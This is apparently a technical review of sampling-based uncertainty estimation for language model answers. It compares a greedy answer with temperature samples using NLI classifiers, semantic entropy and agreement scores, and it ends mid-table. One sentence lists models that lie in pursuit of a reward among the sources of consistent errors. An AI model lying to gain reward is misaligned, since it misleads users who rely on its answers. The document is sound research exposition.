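# Sampling-based uncertainty for open-ended language model answers: comparing the greedy answer with temperature samples by natural language inference

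## Greedy answers, sampled answers and what their agreement means

Uncertainty estimation for language models means trying to give each answer a score that indicates how far to trust it. This is needed because a model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers can tell little from the wording. One family of methods asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree in meaning. These methods need only the text of the answers, so they also work for commercial models whose providers don't disclose internal probabilities. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical use, in which the user gets the answer if the score reaches a threshold and "I do not know" otherwise.

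The model usually generates one answer for the user, using its most predictable settings, and then randomly samples a batch of others for comparison. A second, much smaller model predicts which answers mean the same thing.

### How a model turns probabilities into an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as just this collection of next-symbol probabilities, with an extra symbol that marks the end of the string. Multiplying them along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a question x and an answer made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the last being the end marker,

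p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

A language model defines a probability distribution over all the strings that could follow a question, so someone has to choose a rule for picking one string as the answer.

An invented example, which will serve throughout, makes this concrete. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and ten randomly drawn answers come out like this:

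| Answer | Times in ten samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 2 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney." | 3 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne." | 1 | Melbourne |

For simplicity, suppose that these shares equal the model's probabilities and that the first token determines the rest of the answer. The first token is then "Sydney" with probability 0.3, "Canberra", "It's" or "The" with probability 0.2 each, and "Melbourne" with probability 0.1.

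Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it starts with "Sydney" and stops there, so the greedy answer is "Sydney." This is wrong even though 60% of the samples mean Canberra, because the model spreads its probability for Canberra over three phrasings, none of which gets more than 0.2.

Greedy decoding also has a better-known weakness. As Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, it maximises only the probability of the next token, and this need not lead to the most probable string. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and only one possible ending. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a string of probability 0.3, missing the one with 0.4. In the Australian example, however, "Sydney." is the most probable string, so a perfect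 search over whole strings would return it too. Canberra is the more probable answer only when the probabilities of strings that share a meaning are added up.

Temperature sampling replaces the fixed choice with a random draw. The model picks each token with a chance equal to its probability, after a setting T, the temperature, has reshaped the probabilities:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T),

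where v is the token in question and the sum runs over all tokens u. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches zero the whole probability moves to the likeliest token, which is greedy decoding again, and as T grows the tokens approach equal chances.

Temperature acts on tokens rather than meanings, so changing it can change which meaning a model gives most often, even though the underlying probabilities stay the same. The ten samples above correspond to T = 1. At T = 0.5, the example model would answer Canberra, in one phrasing or another, 55% of the time and Sydney 41% of the time. At T = 0.25, it would answer Canberra 37% of the time and Sydney 62%. Any claim that a model's answers agree therefore applies only to the temperature at which they were sampled.

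### Why the comparison has to be of meanings

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare because the options are fixed. Free-form answers are harder because the same answer can appear as different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A method that counts these as different answers treats differences in wording as uncertainty about the fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford research group OATML, distinguishes between a model expressing one answer in many ways and giving many different answers.

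Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, shows the size of the mistake. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.69.

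*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome", although there would then be serious uncertainty about the capital. Merging the two Paris strings into one outcome with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. This is the semantic entropy, which is calculated over groups of answers with the same meaning. In the Australian example, the grouping turns five strings into three meanings with six, three and one samples.

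Exact string matching is sometimes an adequate shortcut. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) lowercased the answers, removed punctuation and counted exact matches. They briefly tried a trained answer-equivalence model instead and found no meaningful improvement. But their prompts contained example questions with answers, which pushes a model towards one terse format. Exact matching is much less reliable for sentence-like answers. In the Australian example, it would find all three samples that agree with "Sydney." but only two of the six that agree with "Canberra."

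The tool that most of this work uses to compare meanings is natural language inference, or NLI. An NLI model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels:

- Entailment: if the premise is true, the hypothesis is true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" entails "Australia's capital is Canberra".
- Contradiction: the two cannot both be true, as with "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia".
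- Neutral: the premise settles nothing either way. That Canberra is the capital leaves open whether its winters are cold.

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the second does not entail the first. Kuhn and colleagues therefore treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, a test known as bidirectional entailment. They also give the classifier the question along with each answer, because "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing until it is read as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

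The classifier can be far smaller than the model under test because its task is easier. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) note in *Generating with Confidence* that it does not need the other model's knowledge. It can recognise that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are conflicting answers without knowing which is right. It also outputs a probability for each label, so agreement between two answers can be measured by degree.

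### Uncertainty is one thing, error another

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) states the working assumption behind this approach. If a model's training covered a subject, its sampled answers will probably be similar and contain the same facts; if the model is making the facts up, the samples will probably diverge. In the paper's example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because the training text must have mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be spread almost evenly over many words. Repeated samples will then agree about Messi but give Smith a range of professions.

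It is only a plausible assumption that an answer is correct when the samples agree on it. Next-token probabilities do not refer to the world, and high probability under a language model means, as Aboulalaâ says, typical, not correct. A popular misconception can be very typical. Agreement among samples measures how concentrated the model's distribution is. Only a check against known answers can show whether it is concentrated on the right answer.

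In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for a claim that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the instructions are identical. They distinguish confabulations from errors a model makes every time because it learned a common misconception from its training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, or fails systematically in its reasoning.

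A wrong answer that the model repeats across samples is a consistent error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines this strictly, requiring that the greedy answer be wrong and that all k samples have the same meaning as it, with k = 15 and a temperature of 0.5. Consistency is a matter of degree, so this cutoff excludes some errors that the model repeats often. A model that gives one wrong answer 95% of the time would produce it in all 15 samples in only about 46% of attempts, so the error would be classed as inconsistent more than half the time. Fewer samples or a lower temperature would move more errors into the consistent class.

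The answer "Sydney." in the example is an inconsistent error because seven of the ten samples contradict it. If all ten samples had been "Sydney.", the error would have been consistent, and comparing samples would not have revealed it. *TrAC* (2026) points out that voting in general has this problem, since a unanimous result gives a repeated error the same confidence as a well-founded correct answer.

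Variation among samples can also mislead, because a question may have more than one good answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. Cole and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear, but a simple count of differing samples combines the two.

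### Origins

The idea of using agreement between answers to estimate confidence came from work on improving accuracy in problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the single greedy chain of reasoning with 40 sampled ones and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

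Voting of this kind works only when the final answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or options. Wang and colleagues remarked that it could extend to open text, given a good test of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Several groups supplied such tests in 2023. Kuhn and colleagues used NLI to group the samples and computed semantic entropy over the groups. Others checked a separate low-temperature answer against the samples. Manakul and colleagues compared each sentence of a biographical passage generated at temperature zero with 20 passages sampled at temperature 1. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) compared a temperature-zero answer with five samples, using an NLI model's contradiction ratings. Cole and colleagues used the simplest measure, the fraction of ten samples that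 exactly match the greedy answer.

Researchers have continued to use this approach with later models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes agreement across samples among its confidence estimates for models that write a long reasoning trace before each answer.

### A score for the question or a score for the answer

The 2023 methods differ in what they score. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which describes the whole distribution of answers to a question, from confidence, which describes one particular answer. They compare uncertainty to the variance of a bell curve, and confidence to a single value's distance from the mean.

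A question-level score depends on the spread of all the samples. In the Australian example, it reflects the split of six, three and one, so it is the same whether the user sees "Sydney" or "Canberra". An answer-level score compares the answer shown to the user with the samples. "Sydney" agrees with three of the ten samples and "Canberra" would agree with six, so the two answers get different scores.

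The difference matters most when the samples agree with each other but not with the displayed answer. If nine samples in ten meant Canberra and the user saw "Sydney", the spread would be small, and anyone who took this as a reason to trust the displayed answer would be misled. In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) similarly object to averaging over all samples because most applications show a single output, and an average over the distribution may not suit that output. A question-level score is still useful for deciding whether the model should answer the question at all.

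The full procedure for either kind of score runs as follows.

1. Generate the greedy answer. The user sees this one, and the evaluation judges it right or wrong.
2. Draw M further answers to the same question at a temperature above zero. These are the samples.
3. Use an NLI model, with the question included, to judge which answers agree. An answer-level score needs the greedy answer set against each sample, while a question-level score needs the samples set against one another.
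4. Turn the judgements into a number: for the question, a measure of spread such as semantic entropy; for the greedy answer, its greedy agreement, which is the share of samples that agree with it or a graded version of that share.
5. On questions for which a dataset lists a correct answer, the gold answer, test whether right greedy answers get better scores than wrong ones, and choose the threshold below which the system should withhold its answer.

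## Generating the greedy answer and the samples

The procedure used by Farquhar and colleagues is a good starting point. For each question, they used the same model and prompt to generate ten samples at temperature 1 and a separate answer at temperature 0.1. They judged accuracy on the separate answer. They also set top-p to 0.9 and top-k to 50 to keep very unlikely tokens out of the samples. They did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details, but other experiments have found large differences between temperatures, so it is worth trying more than one on a new model.

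### The prompt and the displayed answer

The prompt affects how long the answers are, and so how many ways they can differ. Farquhar and colleagues used "Answer the following question in a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. Kuhn and colleagues put ten example questions, each with an answer of a few words, before each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) told the model to answer concisely and return only the name.

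Short answers are easier to compare because they contain less incidental detail. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answering in sentences was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The clustering treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain. A prompt that asked for the year would probably have prevented this. But a score tested on one-word answers may not work as well if users will see full sentences.

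Each sample needs a separate request, because repeating the question within one conversation leaves the earlier answers in the model's context, and the samples are then no longer independent. The output may also need trimming. Kuhn and colleagues cut the text at markers such as "Q:" because the models they used sometimes wrote a new question after the answer. The greedy answer and the samples need the same trimming, or leftover text can look like disagreement.

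Generating the displayed answer at temperature 0.1 is close to greedy decoding but not identical. In the Australian example, it would produce "Sydney." about 95% of the time and some version of Canberra otherwise. Kuhn and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once (five in their case) and favours the most probable. Whatever the method, it is best to save the displayed answer and score that exact text, because hosted models can return different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero.

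In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) object to generating a separate greedy answer. They group the samples by meaning and take the final answer from the group with the highest confidence. If confidence is the number of samples in the group, this is a majority vote, which would replace "Sydney." with "Canberra." in the Australian example.

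They compared the two arrangements by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and a temperature fitted to the data, taking the answer from the top group raised AUROC from 0.707 to 0.780 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. On TriviaQA the gain was only 0.004. The comparison is not quite fair, because they drew up to four answers from the top group and counted the response as correct if any of them was right. A practical advantage of the greedy answer is that the user can read it while the model is still generating the samples.

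### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the Australian example, top-p 0.9 would remove "Melbourne", because the four more probable opening tokens add up to 0.9. Canberra's share would rise from 60% to 67% and Sydney's from 30% to 33%. Top-k 50 would change nothing, because there are only five opening tokens.

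Temperature usually matters more. If it is very low, nearly all samples repeat the greedy answer, so almost every answer looks certain. If it is very high, the model starts to produce nonsense, and the samples disagree even on easy questions. Kuhn and colleagues measured both effects with OPT, an early family of open models. As they raised the temperature, the samples overlapped less in wording and fewer of them were correct. The AUROC of semantic entropy was highest at a temperature of 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of questions about supplied passages.

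At temperature 1.5 on CoQA, many samples were meaningless combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues manually checked 100 judgements of whether samples had the same meaning and found only 61% correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. At temperature 1.5, an entropy measure that ignored meaning did better than semantic entropy.

Song and colleagues got a different pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose steadily with temperature:

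| Temperature | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.044 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.052 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.062 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 | 0.051 |

The standard deviations come from 40 random resamplings of the results. They are large enough that the table is fair evidence against a temperature of 0.3 but very weak evidence that 1.4 is better than 0.7. A second table has a similar rise, from 0.548 to 0.773. It apparently covers the SciQ science questions, although its caption names TriviaQA. Other figures in the TriviaQA table suggest that the graded answers also became less accurate as the temperature rose. If so, part of the improvement may have come from extra arbitrary errors, which are the easiest kind to detect from disagreement.

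The choice of temperature can also distort comparisons between methods. In the same table, the measure that Song and colleagues propose beats semantic entropy by 0.29 at a temperature of 0.3, but by only 0.08 at 1.4.

Both experiments found that the temperature can be too low, so they conflict mainly on temperatures above 0.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo's further training as an assistant may partly explain the conflict, because such training tends to narrow a model's samples, so the model needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety. It can't fully explain the conflict, because Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct also had such training, and Lamb and colleagues found that 0.5 worked better than 1 for it on all three of their datasets.

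They also tried fitting the temperature, which gave even better results. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy when the greedy answer is the one judged. Natural Questions is a set of real Google queries.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

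Fitting finds a single temperature T for all tokens. In the standard version, it minimises the average of −log p_T(v) over the tokens v of the gold answers, where p_T is the model's probability at temperature T. This penalty is large when the model gives the right token a very low probability. If the model is overconfident, raising T lowers the penalty. Lamb and colleagues also tried a second penalty and used held-out questions to choose between the two. Changing T doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, so the greedy answer stays the same.

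Fitting the temperature usually worked best, but a fixed temperature of 0.5 did slightly better on Natural Questions (0.745 against 0.737) when the groups of answers were weighted by the model's probabilities instead of by sample counts. Fitting also used about 60,000 questions with gold answers for each dataset, and it requires access to token probabilities. Without that access, the obvious substitute is to try three or four temperatures on a smaller set of questions with known answers and keep the best.

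In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) drew five answers per question at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, with top-k 20 and top-p 0.7, for a total of 30. They evaluated confidence scores only for the 15 answers from the three lowest temperatures, because answers from the higher temperatures were worse, but they used all 30 to calculate those scores. They measured agreement between answers by word overlap rather than NLI.

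On CoQA with Llama 3.3 70B, an answer's average similarity to the other 29 answers gave an AUROC of 0.83. A classifier given the 29 similarities separately and trained on questions with known answers reached 0.91. It can learn that agreement at some temperatures is more informative than at others. The main experiments did not test a single temperature with the same number of samples, so it is unclear how much mixing temperatures helped.

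### How many samples to draw

With too few samples, some meanings never appear. A meaning with probability q is missing from all M samples with probability (1 − q)^M. In the Australian example, Melbourne has probability 0.1, so ten samples drawn without truncation would miss it 35% of the time. Missing meanings make the answers look more concentrated than they are, which tends to make the estimated entropy too low.

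Greedy agreement is also noisy. If each of M samples agrees with the greedy answer with probability a, the share that agrees has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/M).

| M | Chance of missing a meaning with probability 0.1 | Standard error of an agreement rate of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.11 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.08 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. With M = 10, the difference between six agreeing samples and eight could easily be due to chance. In the example, "Sydney." has a true agreement rate of 0.3, but about 15% of sets of ten samples would contain it at least five times.

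Experiments have found little benefit from using far more than ten samples. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA with three sizes of OPT and found no significant improvement after ten. Lamb and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions. AUROC hardly changed. Calibration (how closely the confidence scores match the actual frequency of correct answers) improved, but the gains began to level off after about ten samples.

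It makes sense that calibration is more sensitive to M than AUROC is, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions, while calibration depends on their actual values, which are often extreme when there are few samples. An answer with a true agreement rate of 0.8 gets a perfect score 33% of the time with five samples, but only 11% with ten.

I would not read these results as showing that ten samples give a precise score for an individual answer.

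 They are averages over thousands of questions, so much of the noise in single scores cancels out.

### Reducing the cost

Ten samples plus the greedy answer contain about eleven times as much text as the greedy answer alone. As Lamb and colleagues point out, generating this text takes far more compute than any other step. Comparing the answers takes little compute, even though ten samples form 45 pairs. The NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues used classifies a pair faster than their main model generates a single token. Greedy agreement requires only ten pairs, one for each sample. The samples can be generated in parallel, so the waiting time grows much less than the total compute.

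The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. Song and colleagues asked ten versions of each question and varied the number of answers per version. Increasing that number from two to six (from 20 to 60 answers per question) raised the AUROC of their own measure only from 0.812 to 0.820 on TriviaQA and from 0.794 to 0.806 on SciQ. Both gains are well within the error bars.

Another option is adaptive stopping, which ends sampling when further samples would be of little use. Song and colleagues mention something like this as a direction for future work. Suppose that a system displays the greedy answer only if at least seven of ten samples agree with it. A simple version can stop as soon as seven samples agree or four disagree, because the rest can't change the decision. For "Sydney." this takes 5.7 samples on average. If every sample agrees, it takes seven. But the system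 has to generate the samples one at a time or in small batches, which is slower.

### Making the samples more varied

Repeated sampling often returns the same few answers, so one might want to push the model towards more variety. Some evidence suggests that too little variety is harmful. When Kuhn and colleagues drew their samples with a form of beam search, which concentrates on the most probable strings, the samples were about half as diverse by their measure, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

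Song and colleagues add variety by changing the question's wording. They argue that a model should give the same answer to questions with the same meaning, so differences between the answers suggest uncertainty. Rewording might expose some wrong answers that the model repeats when the wording stays the same. In one version, ChatGPT wrote nine paraphrases of each question. In another, an algorithm swapped or deleted keywords and recombined the results. The second version gave a higher AUROC for their measure on all three datasets where they compared the two.

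However, the algorithm sometimes changes a question's meaning. It turned a question about which golfer won the British and US Opens in 1982 into questions about which "driver" or "medalist" did. These questions may reasonably have different answers. Their measure is meant to allow for this by taking the similarity of the questions into account, whereas plain greedy agreement ignores that similarity.

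With ordinary random sampling, the share of samples with a given meaning estimates the model's probability for that meaning. A method that favours unusual answers produces rare meanings too often, so the shares need reweighting before they can be used as probabilities.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Users cannot change the temperature of some hosted models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, accepted only the default value of 1. The provider's documentation for the exact model is the place to check, because the rules vary between models and versions.

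The method can still work if the default settings produce some variation. The first answer can replace the greedy answer, with M further answers as its samples. In the Australian example, the user would then see Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 30%. Alternatively, the system can display an answer from the largest group of samples, but it should not count that answer as agreeing with itself. "Canberra." agrees with five of the other nine samples, or 56%, rather than with six of ten.

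If the answers hardly vary, carefully paraphrasing the question is another way to produce variation. With reasoning models, only the final answers are compared, although the user usually pays for the reasoning behind each one. All these cases need a new threshold, because one chosen for comparing greedy answers with samples at another temperature may not work.

### Whether the settings make the score arbitrary

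As the Australian example showed, the share of samples that agree with "Sydney." changes with the temperature even though the model stays the same, so it is not obvious which share, if any, is the model's confidence in Sydney.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss an objection to inferring a model's degrees of belief from its answers. If a model has such beliefs, they are presumably encoded in its weights. But the user chooses the temperature, which changes how often each answer appears without changing the weights. Top-p raises the same problem, since a value close to zero would make almost any model look consistent.

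They reply that some settings are less arbitrary than others. Training normally uses a temperature of 1, and top-p 1 leaves out no tokens, so with both settings the samples follow the token probabilities that the model learned. Keeling and Street still doubt that this is enough, because nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the frequency of a model's answers reliably reflect its confidence in a claim.

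The objection is serious for claims about what a model believes, but much less serious for using agreement to predict errors. Predicting errors only requires that right answers score higher than wrong ones at fixed settings, which can be tested on questions with known answers. The least arbitrary settings need not be the best for this, since Qwen's scores were more accurate at temperature 0.5 than at 1. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is therefore appropriate for describing the model's own distribution, but for catching errors it is better to use whatever settings do best on test questions.

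## Judging whether two answers agree with a natural language inference model

Bidirectional entailment, the usual test of whether two answers agree, works well for short answers of similar form. It is less reliable when one answer is longer or more specific than the other. A 2026 experiment suggests that a model trained for the task can do considerably better.

### From two answers to six probabilities

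Suppose the greedy answer is "Sydney." and one of the samples is "It's Canberra." The comparison has four steps.

1. Put the question in front of each answer. This gives "What is the capital of Australia? Sydney." and "What is the capital of Australia? It's Canberra."
2. Join the two texts, with a marker between them, and run the NLI model. The text that comes first is the premise and the other is the hypothesis. The model outputs three numbers: z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction.
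3. Convert these into probabilities that add up to 1. For entailment, p_e = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c)), and likewise for p_n and p_c.
4. Swap the two texts and repeat, because entailment can hold in one direction only.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a text classifier with 1.5 billion parameters by their count. It was trained for this task on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Most later work uses the same model or a closely related one.

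### What the question adds

The question turns a one-word answer into a statement, and it also determines which differences between answers matter. "Washington" and "Washington, D.C." agree as answers to "What is the capital of the United States?", but as answers to "In which state is Seattle?" they name different places, and only "Washington" is right. An NLI model given only the two strings can't distinguish these cases.

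Chen and Mueller joined the two answers without the question. They found the contradiction probabilities unreliable for single-word answers and suspected that NLI training data contains too few of them. The missing question may have contributed. Their remedy was to mix the NLI similarity with exact matching:

similarity = 0.8 × (NLI similarity) + 0.2 × (1 if the two strings are identical, otherwise 0).

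With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the mixture gave a higher AUROC than the NLI similarity alone on all four datasets. The gain was 0.023 on TriviaQA and 0.059 on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

Adding the question helps, but a question followed by a fragment still differs from the complete sentences in MNLI. Prompting the language model to answer in complete sentences avoids the fragments.

### Four ways to read the probabilities

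The six probabilities don't yet settle whether the answers agree. Researchers have used four main rules:

- **Strict bidirectional entailment.** The answers agree if entailment is the most probable label in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used this rule.
- **The looser rule.** The answers agree if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Farquhar and colleagues used it for claims in biographies and described it as "non-defeating".
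- **One minus contradiction.** The similarity is 1 − p_c, which Chen and Mueller averaged over the two directions.
- **Graded entailment.** The similarity is p_e itself, again usually averaged over the two directions.

Lin and colleagues tried both graded measures, which keep information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. For example, the strict rule treats an entailment probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

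The rules differ mainly in how they treat "neutral". In the BSkyB example, "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" is neutral towards the full date. The table applies the four rules to this pair and three others. The probabilities are invented and listed in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

| First answer / second answer | First to second | Second to first | Strict | Looser | 1 − contradiction | Graded entailment |
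|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra." / "The capital is Canberra." | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | agree | agree | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| "1 October 1998" / "1998" | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.88, 0.07 | differ | agree | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney." / "Canberra." | 0.01, 0.03, 0.96 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | differ | differ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "I'm not sure." / "Canberra." | 0.03, 0.89, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.93, 0.06 | differ | differ | 0.93 | 0.02 |

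The rules give the same result for the two capitals but different results for the dates. Strict entailment treats the two dates as different answers, the looser rule treats them as the same answer, one minus contradiction scores them almost as high as a paraphrase, and graded entailment gives them a score about halfway. Which result is best depends on why the question was asked. Someone who wants to know roughly when the service started would accept either date, while someone checking a contract would not.

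The last row shows a weakness of one minus contradiction. The answer "I'm not sure" contradicts nothing, so it counts as agreeing with every answer. This matters in practice because some models often decline to answer. Farquhar and colleagues had to add a special rule for refusals when they worked with GPT-4. One minus contradiction therefore needs a separate check for refusals.

Pairs like the two dates are common. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, measured the share of questions whose sampled answers included at least one pair where entailment held in only one direction. Averaged over eight open models, the share was 64% on TriviaQA, 81% on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, 88% on Natural Questions and 93% on SQuAD. An NLI model identified these entailments, so some are probably mistakes, but the treatment of neutral clearly affects many questions.

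The looser rule, however, can match one answer with two others that contradict each other. For example, it matches "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998". These three answers can't be sorted consistently into groups with the same meaning, so the result depends on which answer comes first. Comparing one greedy answer with each sample doesn't involve groups, so the looser rule and the graded measures are easier to use there.

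Strict entailment would produce consistent groups if the classifier never made mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that it does make mistakes, so their groups can also depend on the order in which answers are compared. They inspected the output and found that this rarely mattered.

### An NLI classifier or a prompted language model

A general-purpose language model can also judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave it the question and both answers, asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second, and told it to respond with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". As with DeBERTa, this takes one call for each direction.

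They used GPT-3.5 in this way for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with human raters' and led to good detection of wrong answers. For the biographies, where they compared short factual claims with newly generated answers of a few words, they chose DeBERTa because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data.

DeBERTa had slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it missed more of the pairs that shared a meaning. This is why they combined it with the looser rule, which suits this task. A claim such as "She was born in Lyon in 1932" entails the answer "Lyon" to a question about her birthplace, but "Lyon" doesn't entail the year, so the two would disagree under the strict rule. However, the biographies contained only 150 claims about 21 people, so there is little data to support the preference for DeBERTa on them.

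A prompted model returns a label rather than three probabilities, so it fits the strict and looser rules better than the graded ones. It also costs more per comparison, and a commercial provider can change or withdraw it. But the prompt can define what counts as agreement. For example, it could state that a year and a full date in that year are the same answer, whereas DeBERTa's standard for entailment comes from its training data. Far more capable models than GPT-3.5 are now available, but their labels for a particular kind of answer still need checking.

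### How often the verdicts are right

Kuhn and colleagues checked the strict rule by labelling 300 generations by hand for whether the answers had the same meaning. DeBERTa's judgments were correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. (In their appendix, they report 95.3% for CoQA and 300 examples for each dataset.) With 300 examples, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the difference between the datasets may be due to chance.

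These results are good, but they cover a favourable case, in which the answers were short and came from a single model. At an error rate of 7.3%, comparing a greedy answer with ten samples would produce 0.7 wrong verdicts on average. Accuracy was also much lower for the incoherent samples at a temperature of 1.5.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake the classifier makes. On CoQA, the ten samples for a question had on average 1.27 distinct meanings when the model's answer was correct and 1.77 when it was wrong. Most pairs therefore meant the same, and a rule that called every pair equivalent would also have been fairly accurate. Reporting two error rates is more informative. One is the share of equivalent pairs that the classifier separates, which makes the model look too uncertain. The other is the share of different pairs that it merges, which makes the model look too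 certain. Labelling one or two hundred pairs of the model's answers is enough for a rough estimate of both.

Dong and colleagues tested whether DeBERTa's classifications were consistent, which doesn't require human labels. If one answer entails a second and the second entails a third, the first should entail the third, and this held 97.0% of the time. Contradiction should not depend on the order of the two answers, and this held 92.8% of the time. Because order sometimes mattered, there is good reason to run both directions even when only contradiction is of interest. But consistency is a weaker test than accuracy, because a classifier can make the same mistake in both directions.

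### Where existing tools fail

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) make the most direct criticism of NLI for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They argue that researchers have focused on formulas for combining the comparisons and borrowed the comparison tool from other tasks, even though the tool is the weaker part.

They tested the common tools on four sets of answer pairs, most with 1,000 pairs, built from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to Natural Questions. Besides NLI, they tested two tools that turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, where 1 means the same direction. One was a sentence encoder, which produces vectors for whole sentences. The other used Llama's internal activations at the end of the answer. The table's last column gives the scores of the encoder that Hoche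 and colleagues trained themselves.

| Pair | Desired score | Existing tool | Its mean score | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers to a question | high | NLI, graded entailment | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and the bare gold answer | high | NLI | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | low | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
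| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | low | Llama's activations | 0.87 | 0.35 |

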